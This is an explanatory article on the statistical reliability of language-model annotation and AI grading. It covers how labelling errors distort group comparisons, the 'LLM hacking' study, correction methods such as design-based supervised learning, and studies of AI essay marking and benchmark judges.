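Researchers usually label texts to compare groups, for example to find out whether one party's supporters post more hate speech than another's. Labelling errors matter most when they change the measured difference between the groups. To see how often that happens, researchers have replaced the human labels in published datasets with a model's labels and rerun the statistics.

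### How labelling errors change a comparison

Suppose an AI annotator looks for hate speech in posts by groups A and B. Its true positive rate is 0.85 and its false positive rate is 0.10 in both groups. In truth, 30% of A's posts and 40% of B's are hateful. The annotator's labels give

A: 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 32.5%

B: 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 40.0%

The difference shrinks from 10 points to 7.5. Equal error rates can hide a difference, though they cannot create one. With 200 posts per group, the true labels give a p-value of about 0.04, just below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, while the AI labels give 0.12.

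When an AI annotator's error rates differ between two groups, its labels can show a difference between the groups that does not exist. Suppose 30% of posts are hateful in both groups, but the false positive rate is 0.10 for A and 0.16 for B, perhaps because B's members swear more. The annotator then labels 32.5% of A's posts and 36.7% of B's as hateful. With 2,000 posts per group, the p-value is about 0.005, so a researcher would report a significant difference. The annotator agrees with the gold labels on 88.5% of A's posts and 84.3% of B's, which many researchers would consider good enough. Adding more posts would make the false result look more certain.

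*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can cause arbitrary bias if its errors are related to the variables under study. At that accuracy, the false difference between two groups of equal size can reach 10 points. If one group contains a twentieth of the texts, all the errors could fall in it, and the bias could be almost any size.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records to compare random with systematic errors. In the simulation, a new antibiotic multiplies the odds of a side effect by 2.7, which corresponds to a coefficient of 1.0 in a logistic regression, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no outcomes.

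| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated coefficient (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in patients on the new drug, 1% in others | 94% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in patients on the new drug, 30% in others | 94% | 1.43 |

The two more accurate annotators produced the larger errors, in opposite directions.

### Testing 2,361 comparisons

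The largest study of real texts is *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025). It reviewed 93 papers about AI annotation in social science and found that 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions, and that 48 of those 85 did not address validating the model.

They then collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 published datasets, including recognising humour and classifying sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled about 145,000 texts, with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, Gemma and GPT-4o families, and newer models have since replaced them all. Many prompts came from earlier studies, and others were paraphrases written by OpenAI's o3.

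To turn labels into findings, the researchers divided each dataset into two groups in many different ways. Just under half of the 2,361 comparisons used information that came with the data, such as the author's gender or party. The others grouped texts by length, by whether they contained a certain word, or at random. The researchers tested each comparison in three steps:

1. They ran a logistic regression on the gold labels to see whether the two groups differed significantly.
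2. They repeated the regression with the labels from one model and one prompt.
3. They checked whether both regressions led to the same conclusion.

A false finding (a Type I error) is a significant difference that appears only with the AI labels, and a missed finding (Type II) is one that appears only with the gold labels. In a reversed finding (Type S), both sets of labels show a significant difference, but in opposite directions. The overall risk is the average of two error rates, one for cases where the gold labels show no significant difference and one for cases where they do.

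| Labels from | False findings | Missed findings | Reversed findings | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 26.9% | 32.4% | 4.2% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.8% | 34.5% | 5.0% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random choice of label | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

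Larger models missed and reversed fewer findings than smaller models did, but they produced about as many false findings. GPT-4o had a slightly higher rate of false findings than Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models tested. Labels that contained no information led to the fewest false findings because they seldom led to any findings.

The false findings were probably more common in some kinds of comparison than in others. When researchers divide texts at random, a model's error rates cannot differ systematically between the groups, so only about 5% of these comparisons should give a false finding. The rate for groups defined by author or wording must therefore be higher than the average in the table.

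Even when the conclusion was right, the estimated size of the difference was often wrong. GPT-4o's estimates deviated from those based on gold labels by 40% on average.

### What predicts a wrong conclusion

The risk varied more between tasks than between good models. For GPT-4o, it was 2% for recognising humour, 7% for deciding whether a news article was relevant to content moderation, and 49% for identifying the political leaning of news articles, which was close to the result for random labels.

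Baumann and colleagues used a regression to find which features of a test predicted a wrong conclusion. Together, the features explained about 15% of the variation, which is common for yes-or-no outcomes. The table shows each feature's share of that 15%.

| Feature | Share of explained variation |
|---|---|
| Whether the original analysis found a significant difference | 56.6% |
| The task | 20.8% |
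| Distance of the p-value from 0.05 | 10.2% |
| Accuracy of the labels (weighted F1) | 7.7% |
| The model | 2.5% |
| Examples in the prompt, or more detail | about 0.1% |

Prompts still matter. The best and worst prompts for a model differed by more than 10 points of F1 on average. The analysis counts that effect under accuracy, so the last row covers only what examples and detail add beyond it.

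More accurate labels reduced the risk of wrong conclusions on most tasks, but even highly accurate labels could lead to them. In one task with 489 essays, some labels reached a weighted F1 of 93%, yet half of the conclusions drawn from them were wrong. A rare category could explain this. A model that never assigns the category still scores well, but its labels cannot show whether the category is more common in one group than in another.

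The researchers also found no correlation between the risk and how well human annotators agreed. This is weak evidence because they had removed texts on which annotators disagreed wherever they could, leaving only five tasks with less than perfect agreement. They also applied the alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues to those five tasks. Models that came closer to individual annotators mostly had a lower risk, but passing the test did not make conclusions drawn from their labels reliable.

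### Choosing a result on purpose

A researcher who wants a certain result can try several models and prompts and report only the combination that gives it. The term "LLM hacking" comes from "p-hacking", the similar practice of trying many statistical analyses. Baumann and colleagues also use "LLM hacking" for honest mistakes.

In 94.4% of comparisons where the gold labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Where the gold labels did show a significant difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of comparisons and reversed it in 68.3%. Using only the seven best models, a researcher could still create a false finding in 69.7% of cases and hide a real one in 68.1%.

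The number of attempts explains much of this. Eighteen models with five prompts each give 90 attempts. If each were an independent test with the normal 5% chance of a false finding, at least one would produce a false finding 1 − 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 99% of the time. Attempts on the same texts are not independent, but they are cheap. All the labels from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, including confidence ratings, cost about $520. Readers of the finished paper would see only the model and prompt it reported, and both would look reasonable.

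Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts before the analysis and report the results of every combination they tried. Registration does not help if researchers have already tested the model privately. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers commit to using the next model to be released, since they cannot have tuned their prompts on it.

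### Models with similar scores and different errors

Researchers often choose a model by its benchmark score, as if models with similar scores were interchangeable. Yang and Wang compared models' published answers on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA, a set of 448 expert-level science questions. Models with similar accuracy gave different answers to between 16% and 66% of the MMLU-Pro questions. Among models with more than 60% accuracy, the range was 16% to 38%.

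Two models that were each right on 70% of questions and made independent errors would disagree on at least 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the questions. Even the observed 38% disagreement is below that, so the strong models shared many of their mistakes, as the panels of judges in earlier sections did. They still disagreed often enough to affect research results.

Yang and Wang re-analysed two published studies using labels from eight openly available models. One study was a trial of reading lessons with 5,494 first and second graders in American schools. When human raters scored the pupils' essays, the lessons raised social studies scores by 0.44, an effect size usually measured in standard deviations. With AI scores, the effect was positive and significant for every model, but it ranged from 0.19 with Olmo 3 7B to 0.35 with Gemma 3 27B. For science essays, the effect with AI scores ranged from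 0.11 to 0.22.

All eight estimates for social studies were below the human one, and random noise could account for part of the gap. If a model's scores equal the human scores plus noise unrelated to the lessons, the standardised effect shrinks roughly in proportion to the correlation between the two. Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the human ones, so noise alone would reduce the human estimate of 0.44 to about 0.65 × 0.44 = 0.29. The scores from gpt-oss-120B had the highest correlation, 0.73, which would give 0.32, but Gemma's scores produced the larger effect. This suggests that the gap between some models' scores and the human ones depended on whether pupils had taken the lessons.

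The other study was about how Russian state television assigns responsibility for economic news. Crowd workers had judged whether each news fragment attributed events to Russian officials. Officials were about 24 percentage points more likely to appear in good news than in bad, according to these labels. Labels from gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B also gave a significant positive result, but those from Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B gave the opposite result.

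Gemma and gpt-oss-120B disagreed on 50% of the fragments, as often as two sets of coin tosses would. This suggests that the models interpreted the question differently. Comparing their labels with a small sample of expert labels would have shown that at least one model was unsuitable. The literacy trial is therefore more worrying for careful researchers, because its models agreed fairly well with human raters and the estimates still varied by a factor of almost two.

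### Correcting a regression with expert labels

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) advises researchers to allow for labelling errors in their statistical analysis, however accurate the labels appear. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced one way to do so, design-based supervised learning (DSL), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. DSL uses the same principle as prediction-powered inference but corrects each text's label, so researchers can use the corrected labels in an ordinary regression.

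The method has five steps:

1. The model labels every text.
2. The researcher draws a random sample in which each text has a known chance π of selection, and experts label the sample. With 500 of 10,000 texts, π is 0.05.
3. A program learns from the expert labels to predict what an expert would say, using the AI label and other facts about the text. To avoid testing the program on texts it has learned from, the researcher divides the texts into several parts and predicts each part with a program trained on the others.
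4. The researcher calculates a corrected label for every text. Texts outside the sample keep their prediction. For texts in the sample, the corrected label is

   prediction + (expert label − prediction) / π

5. The researcher runs the regression on the corrected labels.

Suppose the program gives a text a 0.3 chance of being hateful, and an expert would label it hateful (1). If the text is outside the sample, which has a 95% chance, its corrected label is 0.3. If it is in the sample, its corrected label is 0.3 + 0.7 / 0.05 = 14.3. That number is meaningless for a single text, but the average corrected label is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 14.3 = 1, which is exactly the expert's label. The same calculation gives 0 for a text that an expert would label harmless. The errors of the model and the program therefore cancel out on average, however large they are and whichever group they affect.

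As with prediction-powered inference, this guarantee holds only if the researcher knows each text's chance of selection and no text has a chance of zero.

Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 18 datasets and report low bias and reliable confidence intervals. In one of their simulations, uncorrected labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals computed from them contained the true value only 40% of the time.

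DSL still requires experts. Zaghouani (2026) points out in *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* that researchers working in several languages often use AI labels because expert labels are hard to get.

### False findings against missed findings

Baumann and colleagues tested DSL and a related method, confidence-driven inference. The second method uses the model's stated confidence to send experts more of the texts that the model is likely to get wrong, then adjusts for the unequal chances of selection. It also sets how much weight the AI labels receive.

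Simply replacing AI labels with expert labels where available left the rate of false findings between 30% and 38%. With 100 expert labels, confidence-driven inference reduced it to the intended 5%, and DSL also reduced it considerably. Analysing 100 expert labels alone gave a rate of about 10%. However, the corrections raised the rate of missed findings by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mix of AI and expert labels.

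The hate speech example shows why. Suppose groups A and B have 2,000 posts each, 30% of A's posts and 35% of B's are hateful, and the false positive rates are unequal, as before. Experts label 200 posts from each group.

| Labels used | Standard error of the difference (points) | Chance of detecting the 5-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels for all 4,000 posts | 1.5 | 92% |
| DSL with 400 expert labels, at best | 3.5 | 30% |
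| The 400 expert labels alone | 4.7 | 19% |

The study counts a finding as missed if it appears with gold labels for every text but not with the method being tested. A method that uses only a few hundred expert labels has far less information, so it will miss many differences. Analyses that use uncorrected AI labels detect more of them because they ignore part of the uncertainty, but for the same reason they also produce many false findings.

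The claim by Baumann and colleagues that 100 human labels outperform 100,000 AI labels holds only for avoiding false findings. If the true rates in two groups were 30% and 40%, a test using 100 expert labels, 50 per group, would detect the difference only about 18% of the time.

Baumann and colleagues found that DSL did worse on average than the expert labels alone, although in theory it should do at least slightly better, as in the table. With 1,000 expert labels and no AI labels, the overall risk was about 20%, lower than with any correction. Small samples may be part of the reason, since the program in step 3 has few examples to learn from when a category is rare. The DSL software sometimes failed for lack of labelled data, and the researchers had to retry it with other settings. Poor AI labels also add little to the expert labels, and the averages include models with only 1 billion parameters.

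Researchers can also use the sample of expert labels to choose a model. Choosing the one that agreed best with those labels lowered the overall risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

### Separating ambiguous texts from model failures

Corrections of this kind depend on the expert label being right, but some texts have no clearly correct label. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* proposes a way to estimate how much of a model's error comes from the task itself. The method applies to ordered scales, such as grammar ratings from 1 to 4. An error of one level is called a boundary error, and a larger one is called a conceptual error.

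Two people who did not help to set the gold labels annotate a small sample with the same instructions as the model. Their error rate serves as a measure of ambiguity. For each type of error, the method calculates

error due to the task = M × H / (H + M)

where M is the model's error rate and H is the human one. The rest counts as the model's own. If the model is off by one level on 30% of texts and people are on 20%, the task accounts for 30 × 20 / 50 = 12 points and the model for 18.

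The researchers compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-5 on four education tasks, with 150 texts each. GPT-5 was more accurate on all four. Almost all the improvement came from a reduction in the model's own errors, while the error due to the task changed by less than one point. The researchers take this as support for their method.

However, the formula itself produces most of this pattern. If the model in the example improves from 30% errors to 20%, the part attributed to the task falls only from 12 to 10 points, while the part attributed to the model falls from 18 to 10. The formula would attribute 8 of the 10 points of improvement to the model whatever the true cause. It also attributes half the errors to the model when the model does exactly as well as people.

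The formula also compares error rates, not errors on individual texts. A model and a person can each be wrong on 20% of texts but never on the same ones, in which case ambiguity is a poor explanation for the errors. A more direct test would have several people label each text and check whether the model's errors are mostly on the texts they disagree about. Errors on texts where people agree are the ones a better model or prompt could remove.

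Distinguishing boundary errors from conceptual errors may still be useful in practice. People mostly made boundary errors when rating how far a teacher builds on a pupil's remark, and on that task 200 labelled examples improved the model's accuracy substantially. They mostly made conceptual errors when classifying a tutor's moves in a dialogue, and on that task no prompt helped much. The researchers suggest adding examples near the boundaries when most errors are boundary errors, and rewriting the definitions when most are conceptual. This advice is based on only four tasks, so it is more a reasonable starting point than an established rule.

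### Human labels as the truth and p-values near 0.05

Baumann and colleagues treat human labels as free of error. They removed the disputed texts, which makes this assumption more plausible, but a real project has to label those texts too, and a model may do worse on them, so the reported risk could be too low. It could also be too high, because any mistakes left in the human labels are counted as the model's errors.

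A few labeling errors can also change whether a result is significant when its p-value is close to 0.05. Suppose gold labels mark 300 of 1,000 texts in one group and 340 of 1,000 in the other. The p-value is 0.055, so the difference is not significant. If an AI annotator wrongly marks two more texts in the second group, the p-value falls to 0.044. This counts as a false finding in the study, even though the two results are practically the same. The rate of false findings in the study approached 70% when the p-value from the gold labels was close to 0.05.

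Baumann and colleagues tested whether the AI and gold labels gave significantly different estimates. The estimates differed significantly in 58% to 66% of the cases where the AI labels led to a wrong conclusion, depending on the model, and in 21% to 28% of the cases where they led to a right one. So for at least a third of the wrong conclusions, the difference between the estimates could be due to chance. In another check, the researchers allowed for the possibility that the gold labels had led to a wrong conclusion. The overall risk of a wrong conclusion stayed about the same, but GPT-4o's rate of false findings rose by about 12 percentage points while its rate of missed findings fell.

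The 31% is also not an estimate of how many published findings are wrong, because the researchers generated the comparisons automatically. In a real study, researchers choose questions they expect to be able to answer, often with larger differences. The two re-analyses by Yang and Wang kept the original questions and methods, so they are more realistic, but two studies are too few to show how common the problem is.

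## AI grading in use: student essays, benchmarks and company reports

Baumann and colleagues could count a model's errors because people had already labelled every text. Schools and companies usually use an AI judge to avoid this labelling, so they seldom have human marks to compare with the judge's. University essays are a useful exception, because staff have already marked them for students' degrees.

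### Psychology essays from three universities

The largest recent test on such essays comes from OpRaise, a project led from the University of Cambridge. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) used 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan University. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked them out of 100. The researchers used a fifth of the assignments to choose the best of 27 prompts for each model and tested the models on the other 608.

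British universities group marks into bands: first (70 and above), upper second (60–69), lower second (50–59), third (40–49) and fail. The table compares the staff's marks with a weighted average of the three models' marks.

| University | Assignments | Same band | Average gap in marks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.68 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.48 |
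| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.39 |

A program that gave every assignment an upper second would have matched the staff's band 53% of the time at Cambridge and 36% at Manchester Metropolitan. The models beat that rate by 10 percentage points at Cambridge but did no better at Manchester Metropolitan. The rank correlations show that they still had some ability to tell better work from worse.

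No model was best everywhere. GPT-5.4 came closest to the staff's ranking of the Cambridge assignments, with a correlation of 0.67, but had the lowest correlation of any model at Manchester Metropolitan, 0.34. Averaging the models did not reliably beat using the best one.

When the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* announced the first results in May 2026, the researchers suspected that the range of grades explained why the models' accuracy differed between universities. The average gap between the models' marks and staff marks was 3.1 marks larger at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge, but in the researchers' later analysis the mix of grades accounts for only 0.4 of that difference. Even on assignments that staff had marked in the 60s, the models were off by 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge.

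The cause could be the assignments, the students' writing or how consistently the staff marked. All the Cambridge essays came from supervised exams and all the Manchester Metropolitan ones were coursework, so comparing these two universities cannot separate the effect of the university from the effect of the assessment type.

### Marks pulled towards the middle

All three models gave weak work too many marks and strong work too few.

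| Staff's mark | Average error of the AI mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

When staff put two assignments 10 marks apart, the models put them only about 3 marks apart on average. According to the University of Cambridge's announcement, AI is least accurate at the boundaries between grades. That fits the boundary at 70, since a loss of 12 marks takes most firsts down a band. But the models were most accurate just above 60, where the upper second begins.

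A second human marker would also move extreme marks towards the middle, because some very high marks are partly luck. Suppose the average mark is 63, and two people's marks have the same spread and a correlation of 0.6. If the first person gives an essay 75, the second will on average give it 63 + 0.6 × 12, or about 70. The models moved extreme marks towards the middle much more than this. Their marks also had only 46% to 83% of the spread of the staff's marks, whereas marks from two people using the same standard should have about the same spread.

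A marker that cannot tell good work from weak can keep its average error small by giving middling marks. Corsi and colleagues chose each model's prompt by its squared error, which favours prompts that produce such marks. Raising all of Claude's marks by 3.9 reduced its average error from 7.4 to 6.7. Also stretching them to match the spread of the staff's marks raised the error to 7.6, because stretching enlarges Claude's mistakes along with the real differences in quality.

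More detailed instructions helped little. Telling the models how common each grade was reduced Claude's and Gemini's average errors by about half a mark, but not GPT's. Neither a warning against middling marks nor the university's full marking rubric improved any of the models' grading, and the rubric raised Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks.

### Whether the models share a bias

Each model marked 165 assignments five times and gave each assignment almost the same mark every time. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the test assignments, whereas this would have happened on 19% if their errors had been independent. The models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where their agreement with the staff was lowest.

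Corsi and colleagues conclude that a panel of models can make a shared bias look like confirmation. That is a real danger, but some of the overlap in the models' errors could come from errors in the staff's marks. Each assignment had only one official mark, so if staff underrated an essay and all three models marked it correctly, the study would count all three as wrong in the same direction. The researchers adjusted statistically for the staff's mark, but this does not rule out the problem. Only independent marks from more people could show how much of the error comes from the models.

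### Length, vocabulary and sentence structure

OpRaise's May 2026 report, *AI in University Assessment*, describes the models as oversensitive to language. They gave higher marks to essays that were longer, used a wider range of words or had more complex sentences. These features had almost no relationship with the marks staff gave. In its headline, the university described AI as rewarding "style over substance".

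The later paper supports a narrower claim. Corsi and colleagues combined 33 measures of the writing into six broader ones and estimated how each related to the marks. The table gives the change in marks for each one-unit increase in each of these six measures.

| Measure | Staff | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of information | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Range of vocabulary | 0.58 | 0.73 |
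| Sentence complexity | 0.01 | 0.34 |

Staff also gave higher marks to longer essays with a richer vocabulary. Staff and the AI clearly differed only in how they weighted sentence complexity, but the staff figure has a margin of error of about ±0.33, so staff may give complexity some weight too.

The six measures, together with the university, explained 38.5% of the variation in the models' average marks and 11.1% of the variation in the staff's. Random differences between human markers would lower the staff figure, so the gap alone does not show that the models relied too much on style. The data are also correlational, and a test with padded essays would be needed to show whether length itself raises marks.

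### Fifty bioscience essays

A smaller study found even stronger compression. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, published in August, had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria. They tried four conditions:

- A: the model received the rubric and an essay.
- B: the model marked the essays one after another in the same chat.
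- C: the model also received human marks.
- D: the model received human marks with the markers' comments.

Human markers gave an average overall mark of 66.1. The models' averages ranged from 3.6 marks lower to 7.3 higher, depending on the model and condition. Gaps on single essays were much larger, from 24 marks below the human mark to 21 above. The widest gap on any criterion was 40 marks, for the organisation of one essay. Errors on different criteria partly cancel in the overall mark, so the total can look plausible even when the individual criteria are marked poorly.

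The researchers estimated that a model would give about 66 to an essay that a person marked at 50, and about 67 to one that a person marked at 80. Marking all the essays in one chat produced the highest averages and the narrowest spread. Human marks and comments brought only modest and inconsistent gains.

These figures probably overstate the models' errors at the extremes. Only one person had marked each essay, and the researchers deliberately included essays with unusually high and low marks. A second marker would probably have given many of these less extreme marks. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant are also older than the models in the OpRaise study, although the newer models made the same kind of error.

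### How much human markers differ

In an earlier study of psychology marking that Corsi and colleagues cite, the correlation between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory courses and was lower on optional ones. GPT-5.4's correlation of 0.67 at Cambridge falls within the range for compulsory courses. The best single-model correlations at Nottingham (0.46) and Manchester Metropolitan (0.43) fall just below that range.

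The comparison favours the models, because both human markers make random errors. If those errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between a marker who always gave the true mark and either human would be the square root of the correlation between the two humans. The lowest human correlation for compulsory courses is 0.47, which gives about 0.69. Human inconsistency could therefore explain nearly all of GPT-5.4's shortfall at Cambridge. It could fully explain the results at the other two universities only if the correlation between human markers there were about 0.2. That would be very low, but the reviews that Corsi and colleagues cite report values across nearly the whole possible range.

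Models have done better at grading school exams. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, used 32,534 answers to mock versions of the exams that British pupils take at about 16. Two examiners had independently marked each answer. The table shows quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

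| Subject | Examiners with each other | Best model with the examiners | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.65 | 0.75 | GPT-5.5 |
| Mathematics | 0.84 | 0.86 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Sciences | 0.69 | 0.74 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

A model can agree with each examiner more than the examiners agree with each other if its random errors are smaller than theirs. By the same rough calculation, a perfect marker of the English answers would score about 0.81, so GPT-5.5's 0.75 is close to the best possible score.

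Fox and colleagues work for Medly AI, and the answers came from the company's own mock exams. The English result is based on only eight questions, and picking the best model for each subject after seeing the results slightly overstates how well the models perform. This is still good evidence that AI essay marking doesn't have to be poor. Each GCSE question came with its own mark scheme, while the universities' rubrics described good work in general terms.

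In *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared AI marking of structured questions, essays and scientific plots. They concluded that AI marking is valid to the extent that the work can be judged against explicit criteria. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) found that GPT and Llama models with no training for the task agreed relatively weakly with human markers.

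### Comparing pairs of essays in schools

No More Marking sells schools an assessment service in which judges compare two pieces of writing and choose the better one. Software combines many such choices into a score for each piece. The company first asked language models to mark one piece at a time, but No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that the models made baffling errors and often disagreed with the human consensus. The company then had the models compare pairs.

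In a trial with 5,251 pupils aged 11 to 12, the AI judge agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions, according to Schools Week. Human judges had agreed with each other 87% of the time in the company's previous assessment of that age group. If errors are independent and the pairs were equally difficult, each human judge would be right about 93% of the time and the AI judge about 86%, so the AI would make about twice as many errors as a person.

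The final scores may still be good, because random errors in single comparisons largely cancel out. No More Marking recommends that AI make 90% of the comparisons and people 10%, and says this means people see every piece twice. Each piece must then appear in about 20 comparisons, 18 of them by AI. Two human judgments cannot correct a bias shared by the other 18, such as a preference for longer pieces.

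Human decisions can still reveal bias in the AI's judging. A comparison involves two pieces, so an assessment of 5,000 pieces would include about 5,000 human decisions. If the pairs that people judge are a random selection, the company could use these decisions to test whether the AI favours long texts or particular groups of pupils. No More Marking's *Updates from our AI assessment projects* counts more than 200,000 pieces of writing and reports that AI and human judging give very similar results. These figures come from the company that sells the service, and agreement between overall results is weaker evidence than a test for particular biases.

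In May 2026, New Zealand's exam authority, NZQA, used an automated scoring model to assess a national writing standard. According to NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*, people check many of the results, especially those near the boundary between pass and fail. NZQA has commissioned outside reviews, and it reports that the one by NZCER (2026), an educational research council, found no substantial differences by gender, ethnicity or socioeconomic group in how well the model agreed with human markers. NZQA built the model for this purpose and retrains it after each exam, so its record may not apply to general chatbots.

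### Benchmarks that a model scores

Many tests of AI models now rely on an AI judge for every score, so a check of the judge is part of the evidence for the result. For example, OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) has 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for good answers, and GPT-4.1 decides which ones each answer meets.

To check GPT-4.1's grading, the researchers had physicians decide whether answers met 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met", and did better than the average physician in five of the benchmark's seven themes. The average physician is a reasonable standard when physicians disagree among themselves. But the check did not cover the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations, which may require more specialised knowledge.

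*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, tests whether AI systems can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. Its rubrics divide the work into 8,316 small requirements. A judge based on o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83 on a set of attempts that people had graded.

Neither figure rules out the possibility that the judge's error rates differ between the tested models. This is a particular concern when a developer uses its own model to grade its products, because there is evidence that some judges favor their own output. Reporting the judge's true and false positive rates separately for each tested model would show whether its error rates differ. A new judge would also need a new check, because these results apply only to GPT-4.1 and o3-mini.

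### A company that rates its own progress

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic calls this measure the R&D Automation Index and acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, which have no obvious gold label to be checked against.

False positives probably explain little of the rise from February to August. If the models labelled less than 1% of the work as led by Claude in February, and they were better than chance, their false positive rate that month was also below 1%. If their error rates then stayed the same, false positives could account for at most about one percentage point of the 26% in August.

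But the error rates may have changed. Claude's role may have become harder to judge as it took on more of the work, and a newer rating model might apply a looser definition of "led". Anthropic acknowledges a possible bias but doesn't measure it. A stronger check would be for people outside the company to rate a random sample of the work from both months, without seeing the models' ratings.

### Google's advice on auditing judges

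In October 2026, Google published guidance for companies that use AI judges. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes three recommendations:

1. Have the judge score the same output several times, and treat large changes as a sign that the rubric is unclear.
2. Compare its scores with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement.
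3. Use separate judges for separate criteria, and run at least two different models on the same output.

The second recommendation is the most important, because a judge that passes everything can still have a high plain agreement rate. The OpRaise results show that the other two are not enough, since the models gave almost the same marks on every run and agreed closely with each other, yet undermarked first-class work by about 12 marks.

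Google also suggests that comparing models can help teams notice declining quality without immediate human review. When models disagree, at least one must be wrong, so disagreement is a useful warning, but teams would miss mistakes that the models share.

### What records of use leave out

Records of use contain ordinary essays and answers, in the mix that normally occurs, with the prompts and models that people chose. They can show how often a problem arises in practice, which an experiment with altered texts cannot. They also show differences between settings that a test at a single university would miss, such as the one between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan.

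The main weakness of AI grading in these settings is that most items have no gold label. When institutions check AI marks, they often choose the ones that look doubtful. Suppose a university fails essays below 40 and has staff re-mark any essay that the AI puts between 35 and 45. If the AI adds 12 marks to an essay that deserves 36, the essay gets 48 and staff don't re-mark it. The checks improve the marks near the boundary, but they cannot show how accurate the AI is elsewhere.

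Human checks may also lose their independence. OpRaise warns that markers under work pressure may defer to the AI's mark. If they see that mark first and change it only when it seems clearly wrong, agreement will be high whether or not the AI is accurate. To avoid both problems, an institution can have people mark a small random sample of all the work without seeing the AI's marks. Their marks provide the gold labels needed to estimate the AI's bias and correct its average mark. If the sample is large enough, the institution can also do this for each group of students.
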